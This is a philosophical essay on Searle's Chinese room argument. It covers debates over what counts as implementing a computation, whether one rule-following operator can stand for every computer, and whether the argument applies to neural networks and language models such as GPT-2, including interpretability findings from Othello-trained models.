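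Searle began with the fact that the 0s and 1s in a computer are labels people assign to physical states, and almost any states will do. Block had described an electrical gate that used 4 volts for one digit and 7 for the other, and also a gate made with cats, mice and cheese. Carburettors can also be made from different materials, such as brass or steel, but Searle pointed out that nobody would make one from pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, while a computer only needs states that someone can label.

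But if labels are all it takes, anything can be a computer. Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

Hilary Putnam had published a more detailed argument in 1988. He argued that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so a rock is in a different set of states during each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. A simple machine might alternate between two states, A and B. If we define A as whatever the rock is doing in minutes one, three, five and seven, and B as whatever it is doing in the other three, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, exactly as the machine would. The same method works for any machine of this kind that takes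 no input.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answered that a system has to do more than pass through the right states in the right order. It also has to be one that *would* have behaved as the program requires if things had gone differently. If someone using WordStar had pressed K instead of J, a K would have appeared on the screen, but pressing a different part of the wall would have had no corresponding effect. The rock fails this test even for its seven minutes, since a slight change in its surroundings might have knocked it out of the sequence. Chalmers thought that a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the sequence of states in a person's life without thinking, because it could follow only that sequence. Block made the same objection to the wall.

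Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak. A program could test whether each number it receives is prime and then print 0 regardless. If someone added a dial and a complete record of past inputs to a machine that always prints 0, a suitable choice of labels would make that machine count as running the prime-testing program. Chalmers therefore also required the parts of the program's state to match separate parts of the physical system, as the symbols on a Turing machine's tape occupy separate squares. These parts must be able to vary independently and must affect one another as the program specifies. Very few physical systems meet that condition for a complicated program, and there is no reason to think a wall does.

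A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, objects to the wall argument on grounds of computational complexity, or how much work a computation takes. This might matter because, to read the wall as running WordStar, someone would first have to work out what WordStar does at each step and then assign the molecules to match. That person would be doing the computing, with almost no contribution from the wall. Scheutz (1998) reports a related objection from Copeland, that the wall result depends on non-standard readings of the terms for describing how a computer is built.

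### Is computation still in the eye of the beholder?

Searle had expected an answer like Chalmers's. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but would not solve the deeper problem, which was that a physical pattern becomes a computation only when somebody treats it as one. In the same way, a chair-shaped rock found in nature functions as a chair only if somebody uses it as one.

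That may be true of the word "computation", but computationalists don't need the word. Whether pressing K would change a certain voltage doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. Computationalists can say that minds depend on facts like this one, whether or not others call those facts computational. Schweizer's *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* still defends the view that observers ascribe the running of a program to a system, and it uses the simple kind of matching that Chalmers rejected. The dispute is partly about which definition to adopt, but only the stricter definition describes what people pay for when they buy a computer.

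Even under the stricter definition, what a system computes can still depend partly on the observer. Suppose a gate outputs 7 volts only when both of its inputs are 7 volts. If 7 volts stands for 1, the gate computes "and". If 7 volts stands for 0, the same gate computes "or". Both descriptions hold for every possible input, so counterfactuals don't rule either one out. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir examines systems that implement more than one automaton at once and asks whether any theory of implementation can avoid this result. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, one brain might have several minds. This result is much weaker than Searle's claim, because only a few descriptions fit the gate, but it is a real problem for computationalism.

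Maudlin raised another difficulty, which Chalmers acknowledges. Suppose someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a machine, and that connection would have mattered if the input had been different. What actually happens stays the same, but the machine no longer meets the counterfactual requirement. Maudlin found it hard to believe that this could change or remove a conscious experience. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* also attacks Chalmers's use of counterfactuals, without trying to defend Putnam's claim that everything implements every automaton. These objections are serious for anyone who thinks that consciousness is computation, but they give no reason to think that a wall is running a word processor.

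If Searle were right about the wall, no physical property would distinguish digital computers from other machines. A laptop, an analog circuit, a brain and a wall would each be a digital computer for anyone who chose to treat it as one. Searle could still say that running a program is never enough for understanding, but he couldn't use physics to determine which machines that conclusion applied to.

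The counterfactual answer restores the distinction between digital computers and other systems, though the boundary is not perfectly sharp. A laptop is a digital computer because it has separate states that reliably lead to one another, however anyone describes it. An analog circuit may have no such states at the level where it operates, even if someone could describe it roughly with 0s and 1s. On this account, whether the brain is a digital computer is a question for neuroscience, and the answer could vary between parts of the brain.

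## Can one person with a rulebook stand for every digital computer?

Searle described a single room but drew a conclusion about every digital computer. His hamburger stories came from Schank's work, but he wrote in 1980 that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs. He thought the argument would apply equally to SHRDLU and ELIZA, two older programs that replied to people in English, and to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena".

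### From one room to every computer

Copeland's name for the operator, Clerk, is a good one, because the operator does the same kind of work as the human clerk in Turing's 1936 paper. Turing argued that a machine could do whatever such a clerk could do. Searle needs to go in the other direction, from what one clerk can do to what every computer lacks:

1. With enough paper and time, the operator can do whatever a universal machine can do.
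2. A universal machine can do whatever any digital computer can do.
3. So the operator can do whatever any digital computer can do.
4. So no digital computer has anything, just by being a computer, that the operator lacks.

Without the fourth line, some other computer might have exactly what the operator was missing.

*Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room* objects that a computer running a program has something the operator lacks, namely the program. But an operator who has memorised the rules has the program too.

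A more serious problem is that "can do whatever" has two meanings. It can mean that one machine always gives the same answers as another, or that it goes through the same steps. The Church–Turing thesis is about which answers a machine can compute, so it supports the second and third lines only if the phrase means giving the same answers.

### The same answers by different steps

Searle assumed that the Church–Turing thesis shows that the room can run any program. Mark Sprevak (2007) argued in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability* that the thesis doesn't show this, and that the room can't run every program.

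Suppose someone wants the largest of the numbers 12, 45, 7, 31, 28, 50, 19 and 3. One person could go through the list from left to right, remembering the largest number so far. That person compares 12 with 45 and keeps 45, then compares 45 with 7, 31 and 28 and keeps it each time. The next number, 50, is larger, so it replaces 45 and stays, since 19 and 3 are smaller. This method is serial because the comparisons happen one after another.

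Four people could instead run a knockout tournament, which is a parallel method:

| Round | Comparisons made at the same time | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 45, 7 and 31, 28 and 50, 19 and 3 | 45, 31, 50, 19 |
| 2 | 45 and 31, 50 and 19 | 45, 50 |
| 3 | 45 and 50 | 50 |

Both methods take seven comparisons and give the answer 50. They would also agree about any other eight numbers, so in mathematical terms they compute the same function. But the person working alone compares 45 with 7, which nobody in the tournament does, and never compares 7 with 31. Someone who knew only that the two methods always agree couldn't tell which comparisons either method used.

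Suppose understanding Chinese consists in running one particular program, C. A room that gives the same answers as C by another method isn't running C, so we could learn nothing about C from the operator's ignorance of Chinese. Sprevak concluded that a person can accept Searle's argument and still believe that understanding consists in running a program.

This objection differs from the systems reply. Filipović (2017) explains in *Chinese room and program identity* that Sprevak agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but rejects the second premise of the narrow argument, that the operator could run C.

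The same distinction is a problem for some of Searle's opponents. *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis* (Petters and Jung, 2018) quotes the philosopher John Preston, who called the Church–Turing thesis the fundamental inspiration behind AI. Researchers took it to mean that an electronic computer could compute anything a brain can compute. But even if the brain runs a program, a computer could give the same answers by running a different one. Someone who thinks that a mind is a particular program therefore needs more than the Church–Turing thesis to show that a laptop could have a mind.

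### Could the operator follow the program itself?

Searle's 1980 paper contains the start of a reply to Sprevak. Searle argued that whatever formal principles a programmer puts into a computer, a human being can follow those same principles without understanding anything. He denied that his point was simply that different machines can produce the same output on different principles. On this account, the rulebook contains C's own instructions, and the operator carries them out rather than reaching C's answers some other way.

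That is a good reply for any program that works like the serial method. An operator who compares 12 with 45, then 45 with 7, and so on is running the serial method itself. This doesn't depend on the Church–Turing thesis, because the program only requires following a list of instructions.

It also answers Yee's *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, which argues that the room tests only universal machines. A simple calculator has addition built into it. A general-purpose computer running a calculator program has only a procedure for following descriptions of other machines, and the program is one such description. Yee concludes that the room shows at most that universal machines don't understand the symbols they process, and that it shows nothing about other Turing machines. But the operator needn't work like a universal machine. Anyone could memorise the four rules of Turing's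 first example machine and print 0s and 1s without consulting a description. An operator with a good enough memory could do the same with C.

Parallel programs are a harder case. One person can do the tournament's comparisons in turn, writing down the four winners of the first round before starting the second. Whether that person has run the parallel program or only simulated it depends on what the program specifies. If it specifies only which numbers to compare and where each result goes next, the person has run it. If it also specifies that the first four comparisons happen at the same moment, the person has only simulated it.

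Programmers usually treat the timing as a detail of the machine. A computer with one processor can run several tasks "at once" by switching quickly between them, and people don't normally say it is only simulating them. By that standard, the operator can run the tournament too.

### The emulator

Some programs can't move directly from one machine to another. Searle wrote in Scientific American (1990) that the same program can run on an indefinite variety of hardware. An indefinite variety need not include every kind, however. A chip carries out instructions in its own numerical code, which another type of chip may be unable to use.

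The usual solution is an emulator, a program that makes one machine imitate another in enough detail to run the other's programs. For example, an emulator can run a 1980s console game on a laptop. It keeps a record of what would be in each part of the console's memory and updates it as the console would. An operator could keep and update the same record on paper.

This is the best reply to Sprevak, because an emulator does more than reproduce answers. The operator's notes on the tournament show 45, 31, 50 and 19 after the first round, 45 and 50 after the second, and 50 after the third. The four people went through the same stages. If one of the starting numbers had been different, the notes would have changed just as the tournament would have. Chalmers's account of implementation requires separate parts that affect one another in the right way, and the notes can meet that condition if each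 finished round counts as one step.

Filipović argued that Sprevak can keep his conclusion only by giving up part of his response or by accepting one of the standard replies to Searle, which would make his objection depend on that reply. The emulator shows how he could face this choice. If emulating C counts as running it, the operator can run C, and a supporter of strong AI has to say that something other than the operator understands Chinese. If it doesn't count, Sprevak has to explain what is missing from a process that goes through all of C's stages in order.

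Emulation makes the systems reply a little more attractive, however. According to Yee, a computer running a program performs two equally real computations, its own and that of the machine the program describes. The operator performs the first by following the emulator's instructions. One can then ask whether the second computation understands Chinese even though the operator doesn't. Yee thought this possibility supported half of the systems reply, but that it would take a further argument to show that the second computation actually understands.

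### Programs that never finish

The room in Searle's 1980 paper works like an early computer. Someone feeds in a script, a story and some questions, and the operator sends out answers. Petters and Jung compare this to the "batch jobs" of the first electronic machines, which received a program and all its data at the start and printed the result at the end. The Church–Turing thesis is about computations of this kind, in which a finite input leads to a finite output. Most computers now also run programs that work differently, such as operating systems, which respond to interruptions continually and never produce a final answer.

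Petters and Jung conclude that Searle can't use the thesis to extend his argument from one room to all programs. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind …*, list seven ways in which computers can differ from a Turing machine working on a fixed input. None of them makes any new function computable. Most of them also seem to be within the operator's abilities:

| Variation | Example | What the operator could do |
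|---|---|---|
| Interaction | A new message arrives halfway through a task | Mark the place, deal with the message and return |
| Concurrency | Several processes exchange messages | Do a little of each in turn |
| Continuity | A system runs without ever giving a final answer | Keep working |
| Indeterminacy | A device supplies random numbers | Toss a coin |
| Self-reflection | A program analyses its own workings | Keep a tally of the rules and look for patterns as instructed |
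| Real time | A computer measures the gap between two clicks | Read a clock, perhaps too late |
| Richer input | A camera supplies data | Process the numbers, but not turn light into numbers |

Petters and Jung are right that the thesis doesn't settle these cases and that someone has to check each one. But checking them mostly favours Searle. A message in the middle of a task is one more set of shapes, and so is a new page for the rulebook. Petters and Jung accept that a Turing machine can simulate the elementary steps that transform the data. They think the extra complexity comes from the order and timing of those steps, and from how the machine gets its data.

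They put more weight on self-reflection. They imagine rules that direct the operator to work out which other rules tend to occur together, or which ones predict that a task is nearly over. They think this could create a kind of meaning inside the system, which people outside could help connect to the Chinese symbols. The operator would certainly learn something about the rulebook, perhaps that rule 12 usually follows rule 7, but a person could know a great deal about the rulebook without finding out that any of the symbols refers to hamburgers.

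Petters and Jung suggest that an operator who made personal notes might come to understand the conversations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane similarly thought that an operator who memorised the rules and then started acting among Chinese people would soon realise what the symbols meant. Both suggestions are plausible because people are good at working out what unfamiliar words mean, but for the same reason they don't help strong AI much. If the operator succeeds through curiosity and guesswork that the rules don't require, a machine that only followed the rules would not have the same success.

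### What is the time?

In *A note on the Chinese Room* (1993), Hanoch Ben-Yami identified a question that the person in the room can't answer from the rulebook. A Chinese speaker can usually respond to "What is the time?", but the right response changes from minute to minute, so nobody can write it down in advance. Ben-Yami considered several ways to give the room this ability and concluded that each would also give it understanding.

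That conclusion seems too quick. Suppose a clock prints the time on a strip of paper, in numerals the operator has never seen. The operator finds a rule for those shapes and sends out the Chinese for "ten past four", without knowing that anybody asked about the time. Perhaps the *room* now has a symbol that is about the time, since the clock connects the symbol to the world. But this is a small version of the robot reply and has the same limitation. The clock isn't part of the program, so a machine running the same program without a clock would lack whatever the clock contributed.

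The operator's slowness is a bigger obstacle. If a chip carries out a billion simple steps a second and the operator manages one, a second of the chip's work will take the operator nearly 32 years. The operator could keep an answer about the time fairly accurate by reading the clock last, but many tasks don't allow this. Petters and Jung quote the psychologist Stephen Monsell, who pointed out that a person absorbed in a task should ignore most movements nearby but not a sabre-toothed tiger. Even with excellent instructions about tigers in the rulebook, the operator would be too slow to respond in time.

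So the operator can't do every job a computer can. Slowness alone still seems irrelevant to understanding Chinese, although Dennett thinks speed is essential to intelligence.

Timing would matter more if understanding depended on several processes happening at once. Petters and Jung mention the binding problem, which is how people experience separate features, such as a colour and a shape, as belonging to one object. They think computational accounts of attention and consciousness need to consider which processes occur at the same moment. If understanding also required simultaneous processes, an operator doing one step at a time could follow the right instructions without producing understanding.

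A computer with one processor would fail for the same reason, which is a difficulty for strong AI. A supporter could make simultaneity part of the definition of the program, and then say that brass or silicon would do equally well as long as the parts worked at the same time. This position is consistent but weaker than the usual one, because two machines that carried out the same steps in the same order could differ in whether they understood.

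Searle could respond by adding more operators, so that a hall full of people carries out the steps simultaneously. None of them would need to know Chinese. But then no single person does all the work, and Searle can no longer say the system is just a part of one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland thought the mistake of reasoning from the parts to the whole was even more glaring in a version with many people.

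### Does the size of the rulebook matter?

Many readers picture the rulebook as a huge phrasebook that lists a reply beside each Chinese question. In 1981 Block imagined a machine that worked like this, which philosophers now call Blockhead. It had a table with a sensible response for every possible conversation up to a certain length. Blockhead would pass a Turing test of that length, but hardly anybody thinks it would understand what it said.

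Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, estimates how big the table would be. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table covering all of those conversations would therefore be too big to build.

A rulebook that fits in a room must give rules for working out many of the answers. In Choi's example, people outside can ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. A finite book can't list every such question, but it can explain how to add column by column and carry. Choi thinks the same reasoning applies to questions about geography, history and imaginary situations, because people can always ask a new one.

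This leads to an argument from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a task needs as it gets bigger. Each extra word in the conversation makes Blockhead's table 10,000 times longer, while a program that works out its replies may not have to grow at all. To converse well with a reasonable amount of memory, a program has to exploit regularities in language and in the world. A supporter of strong AI can say that exploiting these regularities is much closer to understanding than looking up replies is, and that the room seems mindless only because people imagine a phrasebook. Rey made a related complaint in 2002, pointing out that his own computational theory of thought was not committed to a "conversation manual" model of understanding language.

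The argument is a good reason not to treat Blockhead as a typical computer program. It also supports Sprevak's distinction, because Blockhead and a compact program could give the same answers in every conversation short enough for the table. If one understood and the other didn't, the difference would have to come from how they produced the answers. So an operator who looked up replies in Blockhead's table without understanding anything would not be a counterexample to the claim that the compact program understands.

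But Searle allowed the operator any program, including the compact one. The operator would then add numbers by following rules for unfamiliar shapes, perhaps without noticing that they were numbers, much as Kaernbach's participants did with letters.

Choi goes further and says that the rulebook itself must know arithmetic. On Choi's definition, a system knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent answers it can give grows without limit. A general method for multiplication meets this definition, but a circuit that adds numbers only up to a fixed length does not, even though its sums are correct, because longer numbers would need a bigger circuit. The definition usefully separates general methods from stored answers, but it resembles Schank's technical sense of "understand". Choi sets consciousness aside and leaves the origin of intentionality for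 separate treatment, and these are what Searle thought the room lacked.

The operator and a computer also don't differ in complexity the way a program and a table do. Petters and Jung note that the running times of Turing machines and their alternatives differ only by a polynomial. Roughly, if one machine needs *n* steps for a task of size *n*, another may need *n*² or *n*³, but not 2ⁿ. The operator would be far too slow to be practical, but the number of steps would not grow exponentially, as the number of entries in Blockhead's table does.

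*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) proposes a broader version of the Church–Turing thesis so that researchers can apply complexity theory to minds. In this version, a Turing machine can solve any solvable problem. The paper allows that some problems might be solvable in another way, so the broader thesis needs separate support. Even if true, the thesis concerns which problems a machine can solve, and Searle granted from the start that the machine could answer the questions.

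### Which programs can the operator run?

If we ignore the limits of human patience and memory, the operator can run any program that consists of exact steps on stored symbols, done one at a time. This includes a great deal of ordinary software, whatever its size or programming language. The claim doesn't depend on the Church–Turing thesis or on what counts as emulation.

Some programs need several processors, have to meet deadlines or use the code of a particular chip. Searle has to assume that an operator who does the processors' work in turn, works slowly or emulates the chip is still running the same program. Programmers normally speak this way, and this fits the view that a mind doesn't depend on the hardware. A supporter of strong AI can reject the assumption and say that the operator has never run the program C, but must then say which hardware features C requires and accept that many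 ordinary computers can't run it either.

Clocks and sources of random numbers raise the same issue as the robot's camera, because the operator can process their output but can't replace them. If someone claims that such a device is part of why a machine understands, the generalization from one room to every computer doesn't cover that machine.

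## Does the argument apply to neural networks and language models?

SAM relied on hand-written scripts, but nobody writes scripts for a language model such as ChatGPT. It is a neural network, and training adjusts its connections until it predicts well which words come next in a text. If Searle's argument depended on hand-written rules, it would apply only to a style of AI that is now mostly out of use. Philosophers were already arguing about this in 1990, when neural networks could do very little with language.

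### A network instead of a rulebook

*Scientific American* published Searle's numbered axioms alongside *Could a Machine Think?*, by Churchland and Churchland (1990). They agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought his argument failed to show this and didn't apply to brains or to machines that work like brains.

Classical AI programs apply rules to symbols, and the arrangement of the symbols determines which rule comes next. A brain, on their account, transforms one pattern of activity into another. Suppose a unit in a simple network receives activity levels of 0.5 and 0.8 from two other units, through connections with weights of 2 and −1. It multiplies each level by its weight and adds the results to get 0.2, and the signal it passes on depends on that total. Many units doing this at once turn the pattern in one layer into a new pattern in the next. The weights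 determine which function the network computes, and training can set them from examples even if nobody can state the function.

A network like this might learn to manipulate symbols, as a person learns long division, but it doesn't work by manipulating symbols at a basic level. The Churchlands therefore thought that Searle's Chinese room argument would not apply to it even if the argument were sound.

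They also had a practical reason for preferring networks. Signals travelled about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet classical programs took far longer than a real visual system to recognise objects. They concluded that classical machines had the wrong architecture.

The Churchlands' case combined software architecture with physical architecture. Besides weighted connections, which an ordinary computer can reproduce in a program, they emphasised that neurons work simultaneously and respond to their inputs in a continuously varying way. Modern language models have the software architecture the Churchlands recommended but run on digital chips. The models' success supports the Churchlands' criticism of hand-written rules, but it doesn't show that the models escape Searle's argument.

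### The luminous room

The Churchlands invented a parallel argument to show what was wrong with the original one. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagined a critic who replies that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not enough for luminance. The critic supports the last premise by describing a man who waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

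The critic is wrong, because the magnet does make waves of the same kind as light. The man would have to wave it about 10¹⁵ times faster for anyone to see them. But in the 1860s that answer would have sounded like an excuse, and the critic could have insisted that speed was irrelevant. The Churchlands thought Maxwell could only have said that the experiment proved nothing and that further research would have to decide. They recommended that supporters of classical AI say the same about the Chinese room.

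Searle replied that the two cases differ because physicists explain light by the physical effects of electromagnetic waves, whereas 0s and 1s have no physical effects of their own for future research to discover.

A supporter of strong AI can again argue that the causal pattern shared by all running copies of a program could produce understanding, even though the room seems to contain none. The luminous room is a good reason to distrust that impression, but it isn't evidence that the room, or anything else running the program, does understand. Maxwell had calculated that electromagnetic waves should travel at close to the measured speed of light, but nobody had a comparable result connecting symbol manipulation with understanding.

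### The Chinese gym

Searle had two answers to the claim that networks are exempt. The first was that a serial machine can compute anything a parallel machine can. If the operator can do the same computations as a network and still not understand Chinese, doing those computations isn't enough for understanding.

Searle's second answer was the Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English. Each person does the work of one unit or connection in a network, and together they produce correct answers to Chinese questions. Searle saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what the Chinese words mean.

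Block had described something similar in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagined giving every citizen of China a list of phone numbers to call whenever their own phone rang. The calls would follow the same pattern as the firing of neurons in somebody's brain, and nobody would need to speak. Block asked whether China could then be in pain.

The Churchlands pointed out that no neuron in a person's brain understands English either, although the whole brain does. They also thought a gymnasium was far too small. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, so a version with one person per neuron and one child per connection would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If that many people faithfully copied a brain's connections, the Churchlands thought the natural assumption would be that the system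 could think. This was not guaranteed, they added, because their theory of how brains work might be mistaken.

Searle accepted that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack. But he thought this would have nothing to do with computation, because one person working alone could do the same computation. He assumed that the person working alone would produce no understanding, which anyone who accepts the systems reply will deny.

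### Copeland on what the gym simulates

In 1993 Copeland described the gym in more detail. The players hand each other plastic tokens, green to encourage the recipient to act and red to discourage them. Each player has a list of who should receive tokens and how many. During training, somebody shouts instructions and the players change their lists.

Copeland found two faulty steps in Searle's reasoning. Searle first concluded from the players' not understanding Chinese that the gym as a whole doesn't understand it, which repeats the mistake critics had already found in the original argument. He then concluded that the network the gym simulates doesn't understand Chinese either. His own point about simulated rainstorms counts against this second step, because a gym that simulates a network might fail to understand Chinese even if the network understands it.

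Copeland makes the same objection to an operator who does a network's computations one at a time. He doesn't think it applies to the original Chinese room, because the operator and rulebook there are a symbol-manipulating machine, not a simulation of one. As Copeland describes it, a network works with varying quantities rather than written numerals, and settles into an answer much as molten metal cools into a solid lump.

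This is a strong objection if the network consists of physical units whose activity varies in that way. It doesn't apply to a language model on an ordinary chip, where the activity levels and weights are stored digits. An operator who follows the same instructions with the same digits is carrying out the same computation more slowly, not merely simulating it. This assumes, against Sprevak, that someone who does the steps in turn is still running the same program. Searle mentioned in 1990 that most network programs ran on ordinary computers, and that point supports his argument better than the gym does. But Copeland's objection about parts and wholes still applies, because the operator is only part of what runs the model.

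### Clark's finer level of description

In *Microcognition*, the philosopher Andy Clark took a position close to the Churchlands'. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but he attributed this to the kind of program, which lacks the "variable and flexible substructures" that brains have.

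Clark still thought that a functional description could capture what matters about a mind, as long as it was detailed enough. He called this view microfunctionalism. In a coarse description, a customer's belief about the menu might lead to an order. A microfunctional description would consist of the mathematical relations between thousands of simple units. Clark says, in a passage quoted in Rutgers University course notes, that people's intuitions about the Chinese room begin to shift once they imagine this finer kind of description.

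They may well shift, because it is easier to believe in a mind when the machinery resembles a brain. But a more detailed program is still a list of instructions that the operator can follow. In 1980 Searle had considered the most detailed case, a program that copied every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he still thought there would be no understanding. Clark gives a reason to expect better results from networks than from scripts, but he needs a further reason to think that a program written at the finer level produces understanding when a script doesn't. Chalmers tried to provide one.

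### Chalmers on tokens and representations

Chalmers thought the word "symbol" had caused much of the confusion. It can mean a token, which is a basic item that a program's rules operate on, or a representation, which stands for something, such as an elephant or a restaurant. In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Chalmers (1992) argued that tokens and representations are the same items in a classical program but different items in a network.

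A classical program might describe a circus with the symbols CIRCUS, ELEPHANT and CLYDE. The rules move ELEPHANT around as a single unit, and that same unit is supposed to stand for elephants. But nothing in the symbol connects it to elephants. If a programmer renamed it APPLE throughout, the program would run exactly as before. Searle's point that symbols are empty fits this case very well.

In a typical network, the rules operate on single units and connections, and nobody claims that one of these means "elephant". If anything in the network means "elephant", it is a pattern of activity spread over many units. This pattern is more than a label, because each of its parts has its own effect on later processing. Similar things also tend to have similar patterns, so a network that has learned about elephants may respond sensibly to a mammoth. If someone swapped the patterns for "elephant" and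 "dog", the network would stop working properly.

A computer also stores the word ELEPHANT as a pattern of bits. Chalmers replied that the program always handles those bits as a block, so any other string would work just as well, whereas the units in a network have separate effects. His distinction is therefore about software, and a Turing machine can run programs of either kind. Networks manipulate tokens, and Chalmers accepted that Searle had meant his argument to cover networks. He therefore rejected the claim that they escape the argument because they don't manipulate symbols.

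### Does this escape the argument or move it?

Chalmers expected Searle to answer that syntax is never enough for semantics at any level. Chalmers replied that a brain also follows rules at its lowest level, the laws of physics, and that a neuron fires without regard to what anything means. Since brains have meaningful states, he concluded that Searle's axiom was false as stated. He proposed a narrower axiom, that syntax at one level is never enough for meaning *at the same level*. The narrower axiom would count against a program that shuffles the symbol ELEPHANT, but not against a network.

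Searle wouldn't have accepted the brain as a counterexample. A neuron obeys the laws of physics as a falling stone does, and neither follows rules for handling symbols. For Searle, the brain produces meaning through its particular physical causes, while a program specifies only how to handle symbols. So the example refutes the claim that nothing governed by laws can have meaning, but Searle never made that claim.

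The idea that a pattern gets its meaning from its own internal structure also has a problem. Suppose someone shuffled the units within one layer of a trained network, moving their connections with them. The network would give exactly the same answers, although the pattern for "elephant" would now be a different list of numbers. The shuffle would preserve how that pattern compares with other patterns and what it leads to. This suggests that meaning in a network would have to come from the relations between patterns. But symbols in a classical program can also have rich relations to one another, as conceptual role theorists have always said. Chalmers regarded their theory as the most promising defence of classical programs, and admitted that accepting it would bring the two kinds of AI closer together.

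His distinction weakens one of Searle's reasons for confidence. In the original story, the operator handles the symbols that are supposed to have meaning, so it seems important that the operator finds them meaningless. In a network, the operator handles single activity levels, which nobody expected to mean anything, so their lack of meaning is little evidence about the larger patterns. But the claim that the patterns have meaning the operator knows nothing about is a version of the systems reply, with a better account of where the meaning might be. Chalmers called it a mystery how meaning could emerge from syntax at a lower level, though he thought it no greater a mystery than how meaning emerges in a brain.

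### Running a language model by hand

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that the company OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. These are the numbers that training has set, mostly the weights of connections. An operator with a printed copy of them could run the model as follows:

1. Look up each piece of the incoming text in a table that assigns it a number. A piece may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the table has 50,257 of them.
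2. Use a second table to replace each number with a list of 768 more numbers, and adjust the list according to the position of the piece in the text.
3. Work through 12 layers. In each one, calculate how much every list should take from the lists before it, mix them in those proportions, and then multiply and add as in the small network described earlier.
4. Turn the last list into a probability for each of the 50,257 pieces.
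5. Roll dice to choose one, add it to the end of the text, and start again.

Suppose that, after step 4, piece 812 has a probability of 60%, piece 4093 has 25% and piece 77 has 15%. The operator rolls two ten-sided dice to get a number from 0 to 99. A number from 0 to 59 selects piece 812, 60 to 84 selects piece 4093, and 85 to 99 selects piece 77. If the dice show 71, the operator writes down 4093, which the people outside might read as "waiter".

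For each piece of text, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with about 125 million parameters needs about 250 million operations. An operator doing one operation a second without sleep would take about eight years to produce one piece and about 160 years to produce a reply of 20 pieces. Many recent models are much larger, although some use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece. With 100 billion parameters active, the operator would need about 6,300 years per piece.

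GPT-2 was poor at conversation. Later models have more layers and longer lists of numbers, and some arrange the steps differently, but on an ordinary chip they still consist of exact arithmetic on stored numbers. The operator needs no Chinese to do this arithmetic and might never discover that the numbers had anything to do with language, whereas the operator in Searle's story at least sees Chinese writing.

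So the second premise of the narrow argument, that an operator could run the program without coming to understand Chinese, is as plausible for a language model as it was for SAM. It makes no difference that training produced the numbers, because Searle allowed the operator any program, wherever it came from. The gap that the systems reply exposed also remains, since an operator who spends 6,300 years on one word would not know whether the whole process understands anything.

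### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment similar to Searle's. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place.

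The octopus goes undetected as long as the conversation stays close to what it has heard before. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail here, because it can't connect the words with bears or sticks. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, its replies were useless.

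Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so Bender and Koller's example has turned out to be a poor prediction of what text-trained systems would be able to say. They could point out that people have written a great deal about bears, and that developers now also train models on images and on human judgements of their answers.

The operator in Searle's example gives perfect answers from the start, so better answers from real machines can't count against his argument. Those better answers do remove an old objection to the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Damper's objection from 2001 that a program able to converse in Chinese was close to science fiction, and that nobody could learn anything from imagining one.

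### Evidence of models inside the models

Researchers have also looked at what language models do internally. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model on the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. The model received only lists of moves from about 20 million computer-generated games, without the rules or any description of the board. After training, only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

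The team then trained small separate networks, called probes, to work out the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained model, so the information came mostly from what the model had learned. Next, the team altered the activity to change the probe's output for one disc. The model then suggested moves that fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the team left the activity alone. The model therefore kept a record of the board and used it, rather than just repeating sequences of moves.

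Other results are more mixed. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist, and they performed badly when detours were required. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) still lists evidence both for and against the view that language models have models of the world.

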